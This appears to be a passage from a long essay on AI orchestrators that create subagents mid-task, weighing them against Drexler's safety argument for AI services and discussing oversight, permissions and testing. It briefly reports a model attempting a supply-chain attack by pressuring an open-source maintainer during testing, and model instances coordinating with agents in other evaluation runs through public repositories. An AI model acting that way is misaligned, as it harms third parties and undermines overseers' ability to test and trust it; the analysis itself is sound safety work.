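Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built a system on this idea in *Recursive Language Models*. The scaffold stores the user's text as a variable in a programming environment and tells the model little more than the text's length and how it begins. The model writes code to inspect the text, divide it and call a language model on the pieces. The scaffold runs the code, shows the model a shortened version of the output and asks for more code, until the model sets a final answer. Developers fix this outer loop and the maximum recursion depth (how many levels of calls can be nested), but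 the model decides how to divide the text and how many calls to make.

The gains were largest when the answer depended on nearly all of a text. On one test, which required comparing almost every pair of entries in a long list, OpenAI's GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 when it could write code but not call other models, 58.0 with one level of calls, and 76.0 with three. The average cost rose from 16 to 39 cents.

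More levels did not always help. On questions about large collections of computer code, the open model Qwen3-Coder scored 66 with no calls to other models and 44 with three levels. Zhang and colleagues trace such losses to mistakes in the code it wrote, which spread into the nested calls. The typical GPT-5 run cost less than giving the model the whole text, but a few runs kept searching without success and pushed the average cost above that of giving it the whole text. Zhang and colleagues warn of "exploding sub-call costs". *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with two other open models, likewise reports redundant calls, long delays and runaway token use.

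The outer loop in these systems still belongs to the developer. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, removes it. O'Connor's scaffold still carries out the model's actions, but it no longer decides what the model will see next or whether it gets another turn. Each turn has the form

self-call(*prefix*) = eval(complete(*prefix*))

The model receives a text, the prefix, and completes it. The scaffold then runs the completion as a program. If that program contains another self-call, the model runs again on whatever text the program passes to it; otherwise, the run ends. In the contracts job, the program might keep the eight reports, drop the list of files and start the legal checker.

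O'Connor distinguishes a fixed orchestration policy from self-programmed execution by which states the system can reach next. A state includes everything the system carries from one turn to the next, and the orchestration policy is the rule that turns the model's output into the next state. The policy is fixed if some possible states cannot come next, whatever the model outputs. Under self-programmed execution, the model can in effect reach any possible state by writing a suitable program. The user still controls permissions, such as whether the program may write files.

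Existing models had to learn SPELL, a new variety of the programming language Lisp, from instructions in the prompt. With GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, the SPELL agent solved 40 of 80 command-line tasks, while OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, solved 43 at about twice the cost. At medium effort, SPELL used 7 million tokens on these tasks and Codex CLI used 51 million, partly because SPELL programs discarded old tool results. SPELL did much worse on AppWorld, a test of everyday computer use, scoring 42.1% against 63.2%.

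But the models hardly used their new freedom to create subagents. O'Connor found only two attempts on the ordinary benchmarks, both probably harmful, and telling the agent to delegate did not help. To find out whether the models could delegate at all, O'Connor set them games that required it. In one, the agent had to collect three sealed bids from copies of itself and pick the highest. GPT-5.4 succeeded in all eight auctions and in 19 of the 24 games overall. When the copies had to run in parallel, it succeeded in only 9 of 24, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 22. So the models could delegate, at least in simple cases, and their ability was improving quickly.

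Commercial tools now have the model write such programs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model can write a script for the task. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, the script then runs "tens to hundreds of parallel subagents". Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes this as Claude writing its own harness. The developers still supply the runtime that executes the script.

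### Training a model to delegate

Developers can also train a model to delegate. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with its open-weight model Kimi K2.5. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's technical report, describes the training. The orchestrator has one tool that creates a subagent and another that assigns it a task. To create a subagent, it supplies a name and a system prompt. Unlike the orchestrator in AOrchestra, it does not specify tools or a model. All the subagents run on versions of Kimi.

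During training, Moonshot updated only the orchestrator and kept the subagents frozen. If both had changed together, a wrong answer would have left it unclear whether the orchestrator had divided the task badly or a subagent had done its part badly. The orchestrator's reward had three terms:

reward = λ₁ · *r*(parallel) + λ₂ · *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The performance term rewards a good final result. With this term alone, the orchestrator can end up doing all the work itself, so the parallel term adds a reward for starting subagents. The orchestrator can exploit that reward by starting many useless subagents, so the finish term rewards completed subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the final result is rewarded.

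Moonshot also limited the length of a run, using a measure that favours parallel work. Each stage counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (*S*ₜ(main) + maxᵢ *S*ₜ,ᵢ(sub))

If the orchestrator takes one step to start eight contract readers, and the slowest reader takes twelve, the stage counts as thirteen steps, even though the eight readers together may have taken eighty. The measure tracks how long the user waits and leaves out most of the computation.

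On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the trained swarm scored 78.4% and a single Kimi agent scored 60.6%. Much of this gap came from the single agent running out of context. When the scaffold cleared the agent's history each time its context filled up, the agent scored 74.9%. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the swarm scored 79.0 and the single agent 72.7, and the swarm reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. The clearest benefit is therefore speed, as expected from how Moonshot measured steps.

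One recorded run closely resembles the contracts job. A user supplied 32 videos of a computer game, 24 hours in all, and asked for a web page with a timeline. The orchestrator created 32 subagents, one per video, read their reports and then created nine more to cut clips of the best moments. It had standing instructions to use subagents for large videos, so delegating was only partly its own choice. But nobody had specified the nine clip cutters, and the orchestrator needed the first reports to brief them.

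According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement, the model can direct up to 100 subagents through 1,500 tool calls, with no predefined subagents or workflow. For its successor, Kimi K2.6, the company reports 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey that collects these figures, found no other company among those it covered that had publicly described training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Other companies may do so without publishing it.

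Smaller projects confirm that models can learn to orchestrate. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples of orchestration by Gemini 3 Flash. With Gemini subagents doing the work, its GAIA score rose from 56.97% to 68.48%. The cost per question also rose, from 36 to 68 cents, because the trained model made 56% more attempts. They then changed the orchestrator's prompt instead of its weights, having another model read records of earlier runs and rewrite the advice on when to use which subagent model. This raised accuracy from 72.12% to 75.15% and cut the cost from 70 to 57 cents. Teaching a model to delegate better can therefore raise or lower costs, depending on what the developers reward.

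### What remains when the run ends

When the run on the contracts ends, the lawyer has a list of clauses to change, and the weights of both models are the same as before. The eight readers, the checker and the reconciler have stopped. Each was made of existing weights, a few paragraphs of text and a selection of tools, and the text survives only if the scaffold keeps a log. The twenty-line script survives if the orchestrator saved it to a file. The system either "developed" nine or ten services or only used one service many times, depending on what counts as developing a service.

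Other designs preserve more after the task ends. Anthropic's documentation recommends dynamic workflows partly because a person can read the script afterwards and rerun it. If the contracts system worked this way, the company could reuse the whole arrangement of readers, checker and reconciler for next year's contracts.

*ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, reuses subagents within a run. When a subagent finishes a task, it returns to a pool, keeps the record of its work and becomes a reviewer the next time it is idle. The scaffold, rather than the orchestrator, gives the subagent new instructions and tools for each role, and can create at most sixteen subagents per question. In such a system, a contract reader could later review another reader's contracts with its own five still in context.

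## Whether composing subagents counts as developing a service

Where using a service ends and developing one begins is partly a matter of definition. Drexler mentions four acts that cover the ground between them, without drawing exact lines. Definitions close to his usage would be:

- Selecting: choosing an existing service and using it as it is.
- Configuring: setting up an existing service for a job, by choosing such things as its instructions, context, tools and limits.
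- Coordinating: deciding how several services work together, including the order they run in and what each receives from the others.
- Developing: producing a system that provides a capability nobody could call on before.

Most steps of the contracts job fall clearly under one of these.

| Step in the contracts job | Act |
|---|---|
| Choosing the small model for the readers | Selecting |
| Giving each reader five contracts and no email tool | Configuring |
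| Restarting the third reader with the amendments | Configuring |
| Sending the quoted clauses to the legal checker, and all the reports to the reconciler | Coordinating |
| Writing the script that converts payment terms into days | Probably developing |
| Writing the instruction that turns a general model into a contract reader | Configuring or developing |

### The script and the contract reader

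Writing the script looks like development because it gave the system an ability it had lacked. The system could now turn "thirty days from the end of the month" into a longest possible wait without further help from the orchestrator. Twenty lines of arithmetic may not count as an *AI* service, though Drexler spends a long chapter on combining neural networks with conventional code. A slightly different script would avoid this objection. Suppose the orchestrator had written a program that sends each contract to the small model twice and flags any contract where the two answers differ. That program would be a new AI service with its own input, output and method of catching errors. Models in Claude Code, and in the recursive systems of Zhang and colleagues, already write programs that call other models.

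The newly instructed subagent is harder to classify. Leaving tools aside, the small model is a function that takes an instruction *i* and a contract *x* and returns a report:

*m* : (*i*, *x*) → report

Fixing the instruction gives a function of the contract alone:

*r*(*x*) = *m*(*i*, *x*)

The reader *r* is a different function from *m*, and the lawyer could give it contracts without ever seeing the instruction. But *r* is just *m* with the instruction fixed, so *m* could already produce every report that *r* can.

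Drexler's text supports both answers. He advises people to think about what a service does, whatever system provides it, and he notes that software engineers define architectures by functions and interfaces. The contract reader is a new service by that test, because it accepts contracts and returns payment terms, which nothing in the system did before. But he also writes that new services come from developing new capabilities, and the small model could read contracts before anyone asked it to. The two tests rarely gave different results in 2019, when getting a neural network to do a new task usually meant training it, but they do now because a paragraph of instructions is often enough.

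The orchestrator's procedure also resembles Drexler's account of development, from defining the task to upgrading the service. With the third reader, the orchestrator decided what a reader should find, wrote the instruction and started the reader. When the report showed that two contracts had amendments, it started an improved version. It skipped only one stage, testing before use.

No natural threshold separates configuring from developing. A request to summarise a page adds almost nothing to the model, while a fifty-page manual with worked examples may contain more design work than many trained classifiers. For safety, where the line is drawn matters less than whether a step can introduce a fault that nobody has looked for, and writing an instruction can. If the orchestrator had asked for the payment period but not for the event that starts it, that design error could have led all eight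 readers to report "thirty days" for contracts that allow sixty.

### Matching tasks to services while a system runs

Some of these steps may count as development, and the 2019 text gives good grounds for saying that Drexler's model allows development in the middle of a task.

Drexler writes that engineers can connect tasks to services in advance, which he calls hard-wiring, or the system can do "dynamic matching during process execution". He expects practical systems to use both. To explain how the matching could work, he pictures every possible task as a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together. Each service is a tile that covers the tasks it can perform. A general service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles represents a service that nobody has developed yet.

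He thinks developers could also build this picture into software. One network would turn the description of a task into a vector, a list of perhaps hundreds of numbers, and each available service would have a vector too. The system would compare a task vector *q* with a service vector *k* by a measure such as cosine similarity:

similarity(*q*, *k*) = (*q* · *k*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*k*‖)

The measure is 1 when the vectors point the same way. In a space of many dimensions, two vectors chosen at random almost always score close to 0, so a score well above 0 suggests a real resemblance. The vectors would reflect the kind of work, the subject matter, the form of the output and constraints such as speed. If asked to find payment terms in a supplier contract, such a system might identify a service for reading leases as the nearest match, and either use it or adapt it.

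The search can be fast. Drexler cites an algorithm that could find the hundred nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor. Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

Delegation mid-task also had a working precedent inside a single network. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues built a translation system with thousands of small "expert" networks and a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning during training, without anyone assigning them subjects. But the managing component could only choose among existing experts, so the example supports run-time selection and coordination and provides little evidence about run-time development.

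For tasks that fall into a gap, Drexler adds a second layer of slower services. A metalearning system, one that has learned how to train models for new tasks, could fill the gap "on demand". The first user would have to wait, and somebody would have to supply data and computing power for training. He imagines a third layer, broader and slower still, in which AI research systems search for suitable architectures, training algorithms and data. He expects these high-level developers to work by delegating to narrower services and coordinating them.

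The contract reader fills a gap in much the same sense. The main difference is that the orchestrator creates it in a few seconds by writing a paragraph of text, whereas Drexler expected a round of training. Also, his matching mechanism could be a simple comparison of vectors, while the orchestrator reasons about the whole job, decides which gaps exist, fills them and then directs the subagents it has made. Drexler's report describes each of these activities, but not one general system performing all of them in a single run.

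By the ordinary meaning of Drexler's words, his model covers run-time composition, though the fit is awkward. He writes that providing a service is a distinct task from developing a system to provide it, but one worker can do both in turn. A carpenter who makes a jig (a guide for the saw) and then cuts twenty boards with it has done some toolmaking and some carpentry.

### Covered by the description or by the safety argument

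Drexler makes clear that the model is not safe, so even if it covers run-time composition, that doesn't show that run-time composition is safe.

Drexler explains that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services in effect means the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence. Anyone who thinks an AGI agent could offer a service beyond the model's scope has therefore misunderstood the model or rejected it. But a model that includes every possible service must include harmful ones, and Drexler gives "the service of building unaligned AGI agents" as an example. He also accepts that people could combine services into something that behaves like a single AGI agent. Because the model excludes nothing, the fact that a system fits it is no evidence that the system is safe.

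The syllogism requires a stronger claim about safety than he makes. He writes that architectures built on the model "can readily avoid" the classic risks, which leaves open whether a given architecture does. Elsewhere he warns that keeping to the model "by no means guarantees benign behaviors", even when people mean well.

Drexler's description therefore covers a practice if it consists of services that clients use and developers make, but his safety argument covers it only if the five premises hold or if something else can take their place. Two versions of the contracts job show the difference. In the original version, the system checks forty contracts and stops. In the other, the lawyer asks it to keep the company compliant with payment law from now on, gives every subagent the email tool and allows subagents to start further subagents. Both versions involve selecting, configuring, coordinating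 and developing, so the description covers them equally well, but the safety argument applies much less easily to the second.

Separation is the first of the five premises to come into question, because run-time composition puts the builder and its products in the same run. Drexler says that if a program extends a system and the new code automatically replaces the old, people may call this self-modification when it is convenient to treat the process as internal to the system. The contracts system changed itself by adding ten subagents and a script if the boundary is drawn around the whole system, but nothing changed if the boundary is drawn around the orchestrator's weights. Moving a boundary cannot make a system safer, so it is more useful to ask what actually keeps the builder apart from its products.

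### One model as builder and product

In the examples available to Drexler in 2019, the builder and its product were different systems. A program that searched for network designs produced a network with its own weights, which could recognise images but not design anything. In the contracts job, the same large model serves as orchestrator, legal checker and reconciler. In Kimi K2.5, versions of one model fill every role, and in O'Connor's system the model calls itself.

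Barnett's 2023 objection that the report overlooked foundation models is relevant to separation here, because such models give "general intelligence" a different meaning. Drexler uses the term for the whole collection of services, while Barnett uses it for a property of one large model that can transfer its knowledge to almost any task.

Barnett still expected some specialisation, because large general models cost more to run. A translation service could use a compressed model, while a system doing a chief executive's job might need to be as general as possible. The contracts job partly fits this expectation. The orchestrator picked a small model for the readers to save money, but that model is still general, and only its instructions are narrow.

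Critics thought Barnett had conceded too little. One argued that copies of GPT-4 shared the same memories and largely the same values and had no modular structure, which made them closer to a single unified agent than Drexler's readers would have expected. Barnett answered that GPT-4 did not plot or coordinate with its copies to reach long-term goals, and added that general ability is compatible with a division of labour, since human assistants also have general ability. The first half of this answer is now dated, because orchestrators routinely coordinate copies of a single model. But they do so for a user's task and usually for the length of one run, which falls far short of a shared long-term plan.

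Another participant remembered Drexler saying he could easily imagine the entire collection of services on one floor of the offices of DeepMind, an AI company. If so, the model never depended on many developers. But separation does seem to depend on the system that builds being different from the system that results, and shared weights remove the most obvious difference.

### Drexler's answer

Drexler accepted part of the objection. In 2023, looking back on his report, he wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that language models were far from anything he had anticipated. He still thought the abstract model fitted reality quite well. Developers were adapting general models to particular tasks through prompts and further training, and he concluded that generality makes specialisation easier.

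In 2019 he had argued that packing every ability into one agent would add complexity for no benefit. By 2023 he thought language models, which hold very broad abilities in one network, had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. He also thought general agents might be easier to build directly than he had supposed. He noted that a language model can play the role of a system with a bounded task or one that proposes plans for world conquest, depending on the prompt. Whoever writes a subagent's instructions therefore has great influence over what kind of system it will be, which is another reason to treat writing instructions as seriously as development.

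His main answer was that the separation lies between roles. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler proposes that some models generate plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen actions within budgets and schedules, while separate monitors help people revise the plans. He stresses that this architecture describes roles and relationships, and that large models of any ability could fill any or all of the roles. A month later, in *Role Architectures* (2023), he argued that language models can readily play such diverse roles. In June 2025, he took the idea further in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, writing that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". On this view, an orchestrator is another specialist, one that specialises in dividing up problems.

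The contracts system is only partly an open agency. Drexler argues against merging planning, strategic decisions, project management, execution, reporting and auditing into "a single opaque process". The orchestrator merged four of these six functions, since it devised one plan, adopted it, managed it and reported the result. The subagents did most of the execution, and the reconciler did some auditing. In Drexler's everyday example of an open agency, travel planning, the system proposes alternatives and then makes the reservations. A comparable contracts system would draw up several ways of dividing the work, have a separate run criticise them and let the lawyer choose. The extra work would probably not be worthwhile for forty contracts, but it might be for a job that ends in payments or dismissals.

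Composing subagents brings one of the benefits Drexler hoped for. A plan that other components must carry out has to be in a form they can use, so the orchestrator wrote down what each reader was to look for, and a person could read those instructions and object to them. If a single agent had handled all forty contracts, much of the same division of work might have stayed inside the model. Drexler made a similar point in 2019, when he wrote that putting a complex task into one black box reproduces the task's structure inside the box and hides it. But the instructions show what the orchestrator asked for, not necessarily why, and Drexler says only "with caveats" that people may be able to interpret such plans. The orchestrator is based on a language model, and in the same essay Drexler calls such agents opaque and unitary, and "perhaps not the best point of departure for developing safe AI".

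Drexler's most recent restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), models AI systems on human institutions. Planning teams produce alternatives, people choose among them with advice from AI, and operational units carry out bounded tasks under defined authority. Such institutions have sent spacecraft to the Moon without needing anyone to understand the whole or be perfectly reliable. He concludes that trustworthiness comes from "task and governance structures" and does not require every component to be reliable.

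He does not discuss models that create their own subagents partway through a job, which raise a difficulty for the argument. If the structure makes untrustworthy components safe, it matters who designed the structure. In the contracts job, the orchestrator decided to create a legal checker and a reconciler, and it decided what each would see and count as an error. A faulty orchestrator could design faulty checks, or none, and the structure would then be no more trustworthy than the orchestrator.

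Drexler could answer that people still design the outer structure. Engineers wrote the scaffold, chose the available tools and limited the number of steps, and the orchestrator works only within those limits. This is a good answer, but it means that the argument from structure supports only the part that people fixed in advance, and systems differ greatly in how large that part is. AOrchestra's developers fixed the orchestrator's two actions and the review of each subagent's work, while O'Connor's system leaves people in control of little beyond permissions.

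### What can still be separate

A builder and its product can differ in their weights, the process that runs them, their roles and when they operate. They can differ in some of these ways without differing in the others, and run-time composition preserves some differences much better than others.

Shared models weaken the difference in weights more than the other differences. In the contracts job, the readers still have different weights from the orchestrator, but the legal checker and the reconciler do not. Drexler wanted different weights to leave a product such as a translator without the machinery to redesign itself or build a helper, but even different weights no longer ensure this. A legal checker made from a general model is able to build helpers. It could write a good instruction for another subagent, and lacks only the tool for starting one, which the orchestrator did not give it.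 The safeguard is now the scaffold's permissions rather than a limit on the product's abilities. Permissions can work well, but somebody has to set them correctly each time, and in this job the orchestrator set them.

Nothing in the run trains a model. The companies that trained the large and small models did so earlier, with far more data and computing power than any contracts job could justify, and every copy in the run uses the resulting weights unchanged. If "developing" means training, developing and using remain as separate as Drexler expected. His phrase "stable systems build stable systems" fits the training company and its model quite well, but it fits the orchestrator and its readers less well because the orchestrator's context changes with every report it receives.

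The case for treating the processes as separate is stronger. Each reader runs apart from the orchestrator, with its own context, and sees only the parts of the orchestrator's earlier reasoning that its instruction contains. It cannot edit the orchestrator's instructions or stop the run. If it fails, the orchestrator can discard it and start another. Two runs of the same weights can therefore work as separate components in ordinary engineering terms.

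The separation is incomplete because information has to pass between the processes. A reader's report becomes part of the text that guides the orchestrator's next decision. If the report is wrong or misleading, the product may lead its builder to write worse instructions for the next product. Drexler's developers also learn from their products, but between versions and usually from many copies at once. Here one reader's report can change the plan within seconds. That speed also allowed the orchestrator to notice the missing amendments and fix the problem.

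Roles can stay separate even when the weights are the same, as Drexler's later work proposes, but something has to enforce the separation. AOrchestra's scaffold does this by allowing the orchestrator only to delegate or finish. The orchestrator in the contracts job has no such restriction, and it did some of the work it was supposed to divide, opening two contracts and writing the script. Moonshot's experience training Kimi K2.5 suggests that roles tend to merge when nothing prevents it, since an orchestrator rewarded only for results could end up doing everything alone. Roles can also change while a process continues, as when a subagent in ArcticSwarm becomes a reviewer but remains the same component.

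Whether building and use are separate in time depends on the scale. For any one subagent, building comes before use, because the orchestrator finishes the instruction and only then starts the reader. Across the whole job, building and use alternate. The orchestrator built eight readers, used them, rebuilt one and wrote a script to handle what the others had found. This overlap is consistent with Drexler's views. In *The Platform*, an essay on how people design, produce and adapt complex systems, he writes that the stages "overlap and interact". However, the interval between building and use is now shorter. In the 2019 model, people had enough time to examine a service between its building and its release, whereas the orchestrator may start a reader less than a second after writing its instruction.

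Drexler expected developers to keep the longer interval for commercial reasons, because a development project can spread its costs over many uses. If building and testing a service in advance costs *D*, and each use then gains *g* compared with an improvised service, advance development pays when the number of uses *N* satisfies

*N* × *g* > *D*

Suppose a carefully developed contract reader costs $2,000 and saves $5 per contract in corrected mistakes. It pays for itself after 400 contracts, but this job has only 40, so the company would do better to let the orchestrator improvise. The same calculation favours careful development of the underlying models, which serve millions of jobs, and of the scaffold, which serves every job the company runs. So the commercial incentive that Drexler relied on still protects the parts that many users share, but gives little protection to the parts that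 an orchestrator makes for a single task. If the company saves the arrangement of readers, checker and reconciler and runs it on new contracts every month, the number of contracts will eventually be large enough to justify paying someone to develop the contract reader properly.

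## Testing and human guidance before deployment

When an orchestrator starts a subagent a second after designing it, people have no time to examine it first. Drexler's model assumes that they do examine it, though he never states this premise in a single sentence. Stated in full, the premise is that for any service that will act on the world, people must set its objective and limits during development, somebody must test the finished version as it will run, and a person must then judge the results before the service is used.

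The third contract reader did not fully meet any of these conditions. The lawyer set an objective for the whole job but never saw the reader's instruction, and no one tested the reader before it handled a real contract.

### Where people are needed

Drexler would let basic research run with relatively little guidance, but he writes that developing an application "requires strong human guidance".

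His distinction between participation, guidance and monitoring shows what people could do in the contracts job.

| Involvement | What people do | In the contracts job |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Carry out a step inside the process, which may have to wait for them | The lawyer approves the plan before the readers start |
| Guidance | Set objectives and assess results | The lawyer writes the request and judges the final list |
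| Monitoring | Watch for danger so that somebody can intervene | An engineer follows the log and can stop the run |

In Drexler's model, guiding research includes trying new components in applications and using the results to decide where effort should go next. Monitoring covers information flows, resource allocation and the abilities of finished components.

Drexler argues that neither testing nor human guidance need slow basic research, but he excludes application development from that discussion. His 2019 report therefore gives no reason to think that a system could develop applications at machine speed and still have people examine them properly.

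### Building and using at once

A contract reader looks like an application because it works for a client, and the company will change contracts because of its reports. The orchestrator builds it and uses it immediately, so run-time composition seems to be application development with no interval between building and use, though both parts of that description need some qualification.

Some composed teams do basic research, as when an orchestrator creates subagents to look for a better training algorithm. Drexler thinks this kind of product needs little guidance, but his reasoning doesn't cover what the subagents do while they work. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a UK AI Security Institute announcement that Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attempted a real supply-chain attack during cybersecurity testing. Such an attack reaches its victims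 through software they depend on, and the model attempted it by pressuring the maintainer of an open-source project. This happened in a test run, which nobody had released as an application. A research team therefore needs little guidance only if something confines its work to the laboratory.

The contract readers start work as soon as they are built, with no interval for testing. But they report only to the orchestrator, and nothing leaves the system until the lawyer receives the list, so the lawyer can check it before writing to any supplier. If the readers could send email, they could affect the outside world before anyone checked their work.

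Checking the final list is still a weak substitute for testing the readers. The list contains the contracts the readers flagged for changes, so the lawyer can easily catch one that should not be there. But to find a contract that a reader wrongly passed, the lawyer would have to reread the contracts left off the list.

The orchestrator could also have tested the reader's instruction on the two contracts it had already opened while planning, and compared the reports with what it had seen. This would have taken two short model calls. If the thirty days in one of those contracts ran from the end of the month, the test might have shown whether the instruction covered the starting event.

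Developers can also allow time for human approval. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, covers systems in which the user approves steps as the agent works. In Drexler's terms this is participation, and the work may have to wait for the user. A lawyer could read a plan for ten subagents in a few minutes, but a person asked to approve each of several hundred subagents would probably soon stop reading the requests.

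The lack of an interval before deployment is therefore partly a design choice. But a pause of a few minutes is too short for the extensive testing Drexler had in mind, which every new team may need.

### More teams than anyone could test

Suppose that an orchestrator can give each subagent any selection of ten optional tools, one of three models and one of five packages of context. Each tool is either present or absent, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, selections. The number of possible subagent types is

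1,024 × 3 × 5 = 15,360

If three subagents work in sequence, and the same type can appear more than once, the number of possible teams is

15,360³ ≈ 3.6 trillion

At a thousand tests per second, trying each team once would take about 115 years, even without counting differences in the subagents' instructions. If instructions differed only in whether they included each of twenty details, such as the event that starts the payment period, there would be about 16 billion types of subagent.

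Testing all 3.6 trillion possible teams before release is impossible, but this is less alarming than it sounds. Ordinary software also has more possible states than anyone could test, and people rely on it every day. Many of the possible teams make no sense, and many others differ only in a tool that no subagent would use.

Developers can reduce the number of possible teams by offering fewer choices. If they replace ten optional tools with three fixed bundles, there are 45 types of subagent and 91,125 teams of three. At one test per second, a computer could test every team in just over a day. The orchestrator would lose some flexibility, and the instructions would still vary.

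*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that predicting a team's likely failures from its specification alone, without running the team, appears feasible, at least at the level of detail of its experiment. In one of its cases, agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later agents gave a confident answer without checking that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. A program could look for missing checks of this kind just before a team starts. The evidence comes from a few case studies, so such a program could supplement testing but not replace it.

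### Testing the composer

It is better for developers to test the orchestrator on a sample of requests, just as they test a translation system without trying every possible sentence. They can let the orchestrator compose any team for each request and count how often the whole job fails. This method fits the examination premise quite well because the orchestrator and its scaffold are a product that people build, test and release.

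The mathematics is simple. If each run fails with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose that 3,000 runs produce no failures. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3,000, which equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.001. If the true failure rate were higher than 0.1%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so statisticians give 0.1% as the upper bound at 95% confidence. For a large number of runs *n*, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

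A bound of 0.1% on the failure rate may be good enough for contract reviews, though a company that runs 10,000 of them a year could still have about ten failures. If each job ended in a large payment, the company might want a bound of one in a million, which would take about three million test runs without a failure.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the testers use sixty requests and run each one fifty times. If a failure depends entirely on the request, they have in effect run only sixty tests, and the bound is about 5%. Agents can also undermine independence. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute found that instances of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs.

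The bound applies only to requests like those in the sample. If one request in 10,000 is of some unusual kind, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none, but the company will still receive such requests. The testers would also learn little about how the service handles leases in Portuguese from tests on English supplier contracts, however many they ran.

Graders also have to recognise the failures. If they notice only half, the bound on the failure rate doubles to 0.2%. To grade a contracts job properly, a person would have to read all forty contracts, or 120,000 readings for 3,000 different jobs. Developers would probably use contracts with known answers, which may be easier than real ones, or an automated grader, which makes its own mistakes.

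Finally, the result applies to the version the developers tested. A new model, a different set of tools, or even a repeat of the same training may change the teams that the orchestrator composes. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), a study of systems that learn how to arrange their agents, notes that one method can produce different arrangements because of its training data and chance. The study therefore repeats its training and testing three times.

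The company could reduce some of these problems by testing the orchestrator on real jobs, since the sample would then come from its actual work. A person could check every answer for the first few thousand requests, and the company could reduce the checking only if the checks keep finding no errors. But the orchestrator would already be in use, so a person would have to check each answer before it took effect.

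### Reliable parts and unreliable teams

It would be much cheaper to test each kind of subagent once and infer how a team of them will behave. Suppose each of the eight readers makes a mistake in 1% of jobs, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them makes a mistake is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

A checker that corrected three quarters of the mistakes would reduce this to about 2%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves a more general result for agents whose outputs nobody checks. If their errors are independent, a team of *n* agents is at most *n* times as likely to fail as a single agent.

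This calculation assumes that every failure starts as a mistake inside one of the parts, and research on real teams shows that many arise in other ways. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. They found that the gains over single agents were often minimal. From the failures they built a taxonomy called MAST, with 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

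- Faults in the system's design, such as an agent that departs from its assigned role or a missing rule about when to stop.
- Breakdowns between agents, such as one agent ignoring what another has told it.
- Faults in verification, such as a check that is incomplete or wrong.

The models in that study are now old, so its failure rates are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use its three categories. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which argues that autonomous AI needs human judgement built into its structure, matches each category to a place for checks: the specifications given to each agent, the handoffs between agents and the criteria for accepting the joint result. In the contracts job, the orchestrator decided all three. Testing the two models separately would have missed those decisions, so anyone who wanted to examine the team would have had to examine them as well.

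The likely failures also change with the design of the team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private. These teams avoid some older failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, but have new ones, such as never discovering an ability that one of the agents has. Tests based on known failures could therefore miss those of a new design.

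*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of agent team, in 260 configurations covering nine models and six benchmarks. Every configuration had the same prompts, tools and computing budget, so teams could not do better just by using more tokens. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved by a single agent and by a team with a central orchestrator.

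| Type of task | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | about 32 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 |
| Software repairs | 52.2 | 50.6 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 27.8 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 |

The financial questions are easy to split, because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. The steps in the Minecraft tasks have to happen in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. The team used much of its budget on messages because it gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although neither job needed a separate agent. Across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, performance fell by an average of 0.3%. The researchers had fixed each team's structure in advance, and an orchestrator free to choose might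 have left the wall to one agent.

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of isolated agents and 4.4-fold in teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the 17.2 and 4.4 figures beside its theorem about the probability of failure, but they cannot be ratios of probabilities. Kim and colleagues used at most four agents, so the theorem would limit the ratio to four.

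Their results offer some support for testing the composer. A statistical model based on features such as the number of tools and a single agent's success picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. It therefore seems easier to predict which arrangement suits a new task than how often that arrangement will succeed, and a safety test needs the success rate.

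### When well-behaved agents form a team

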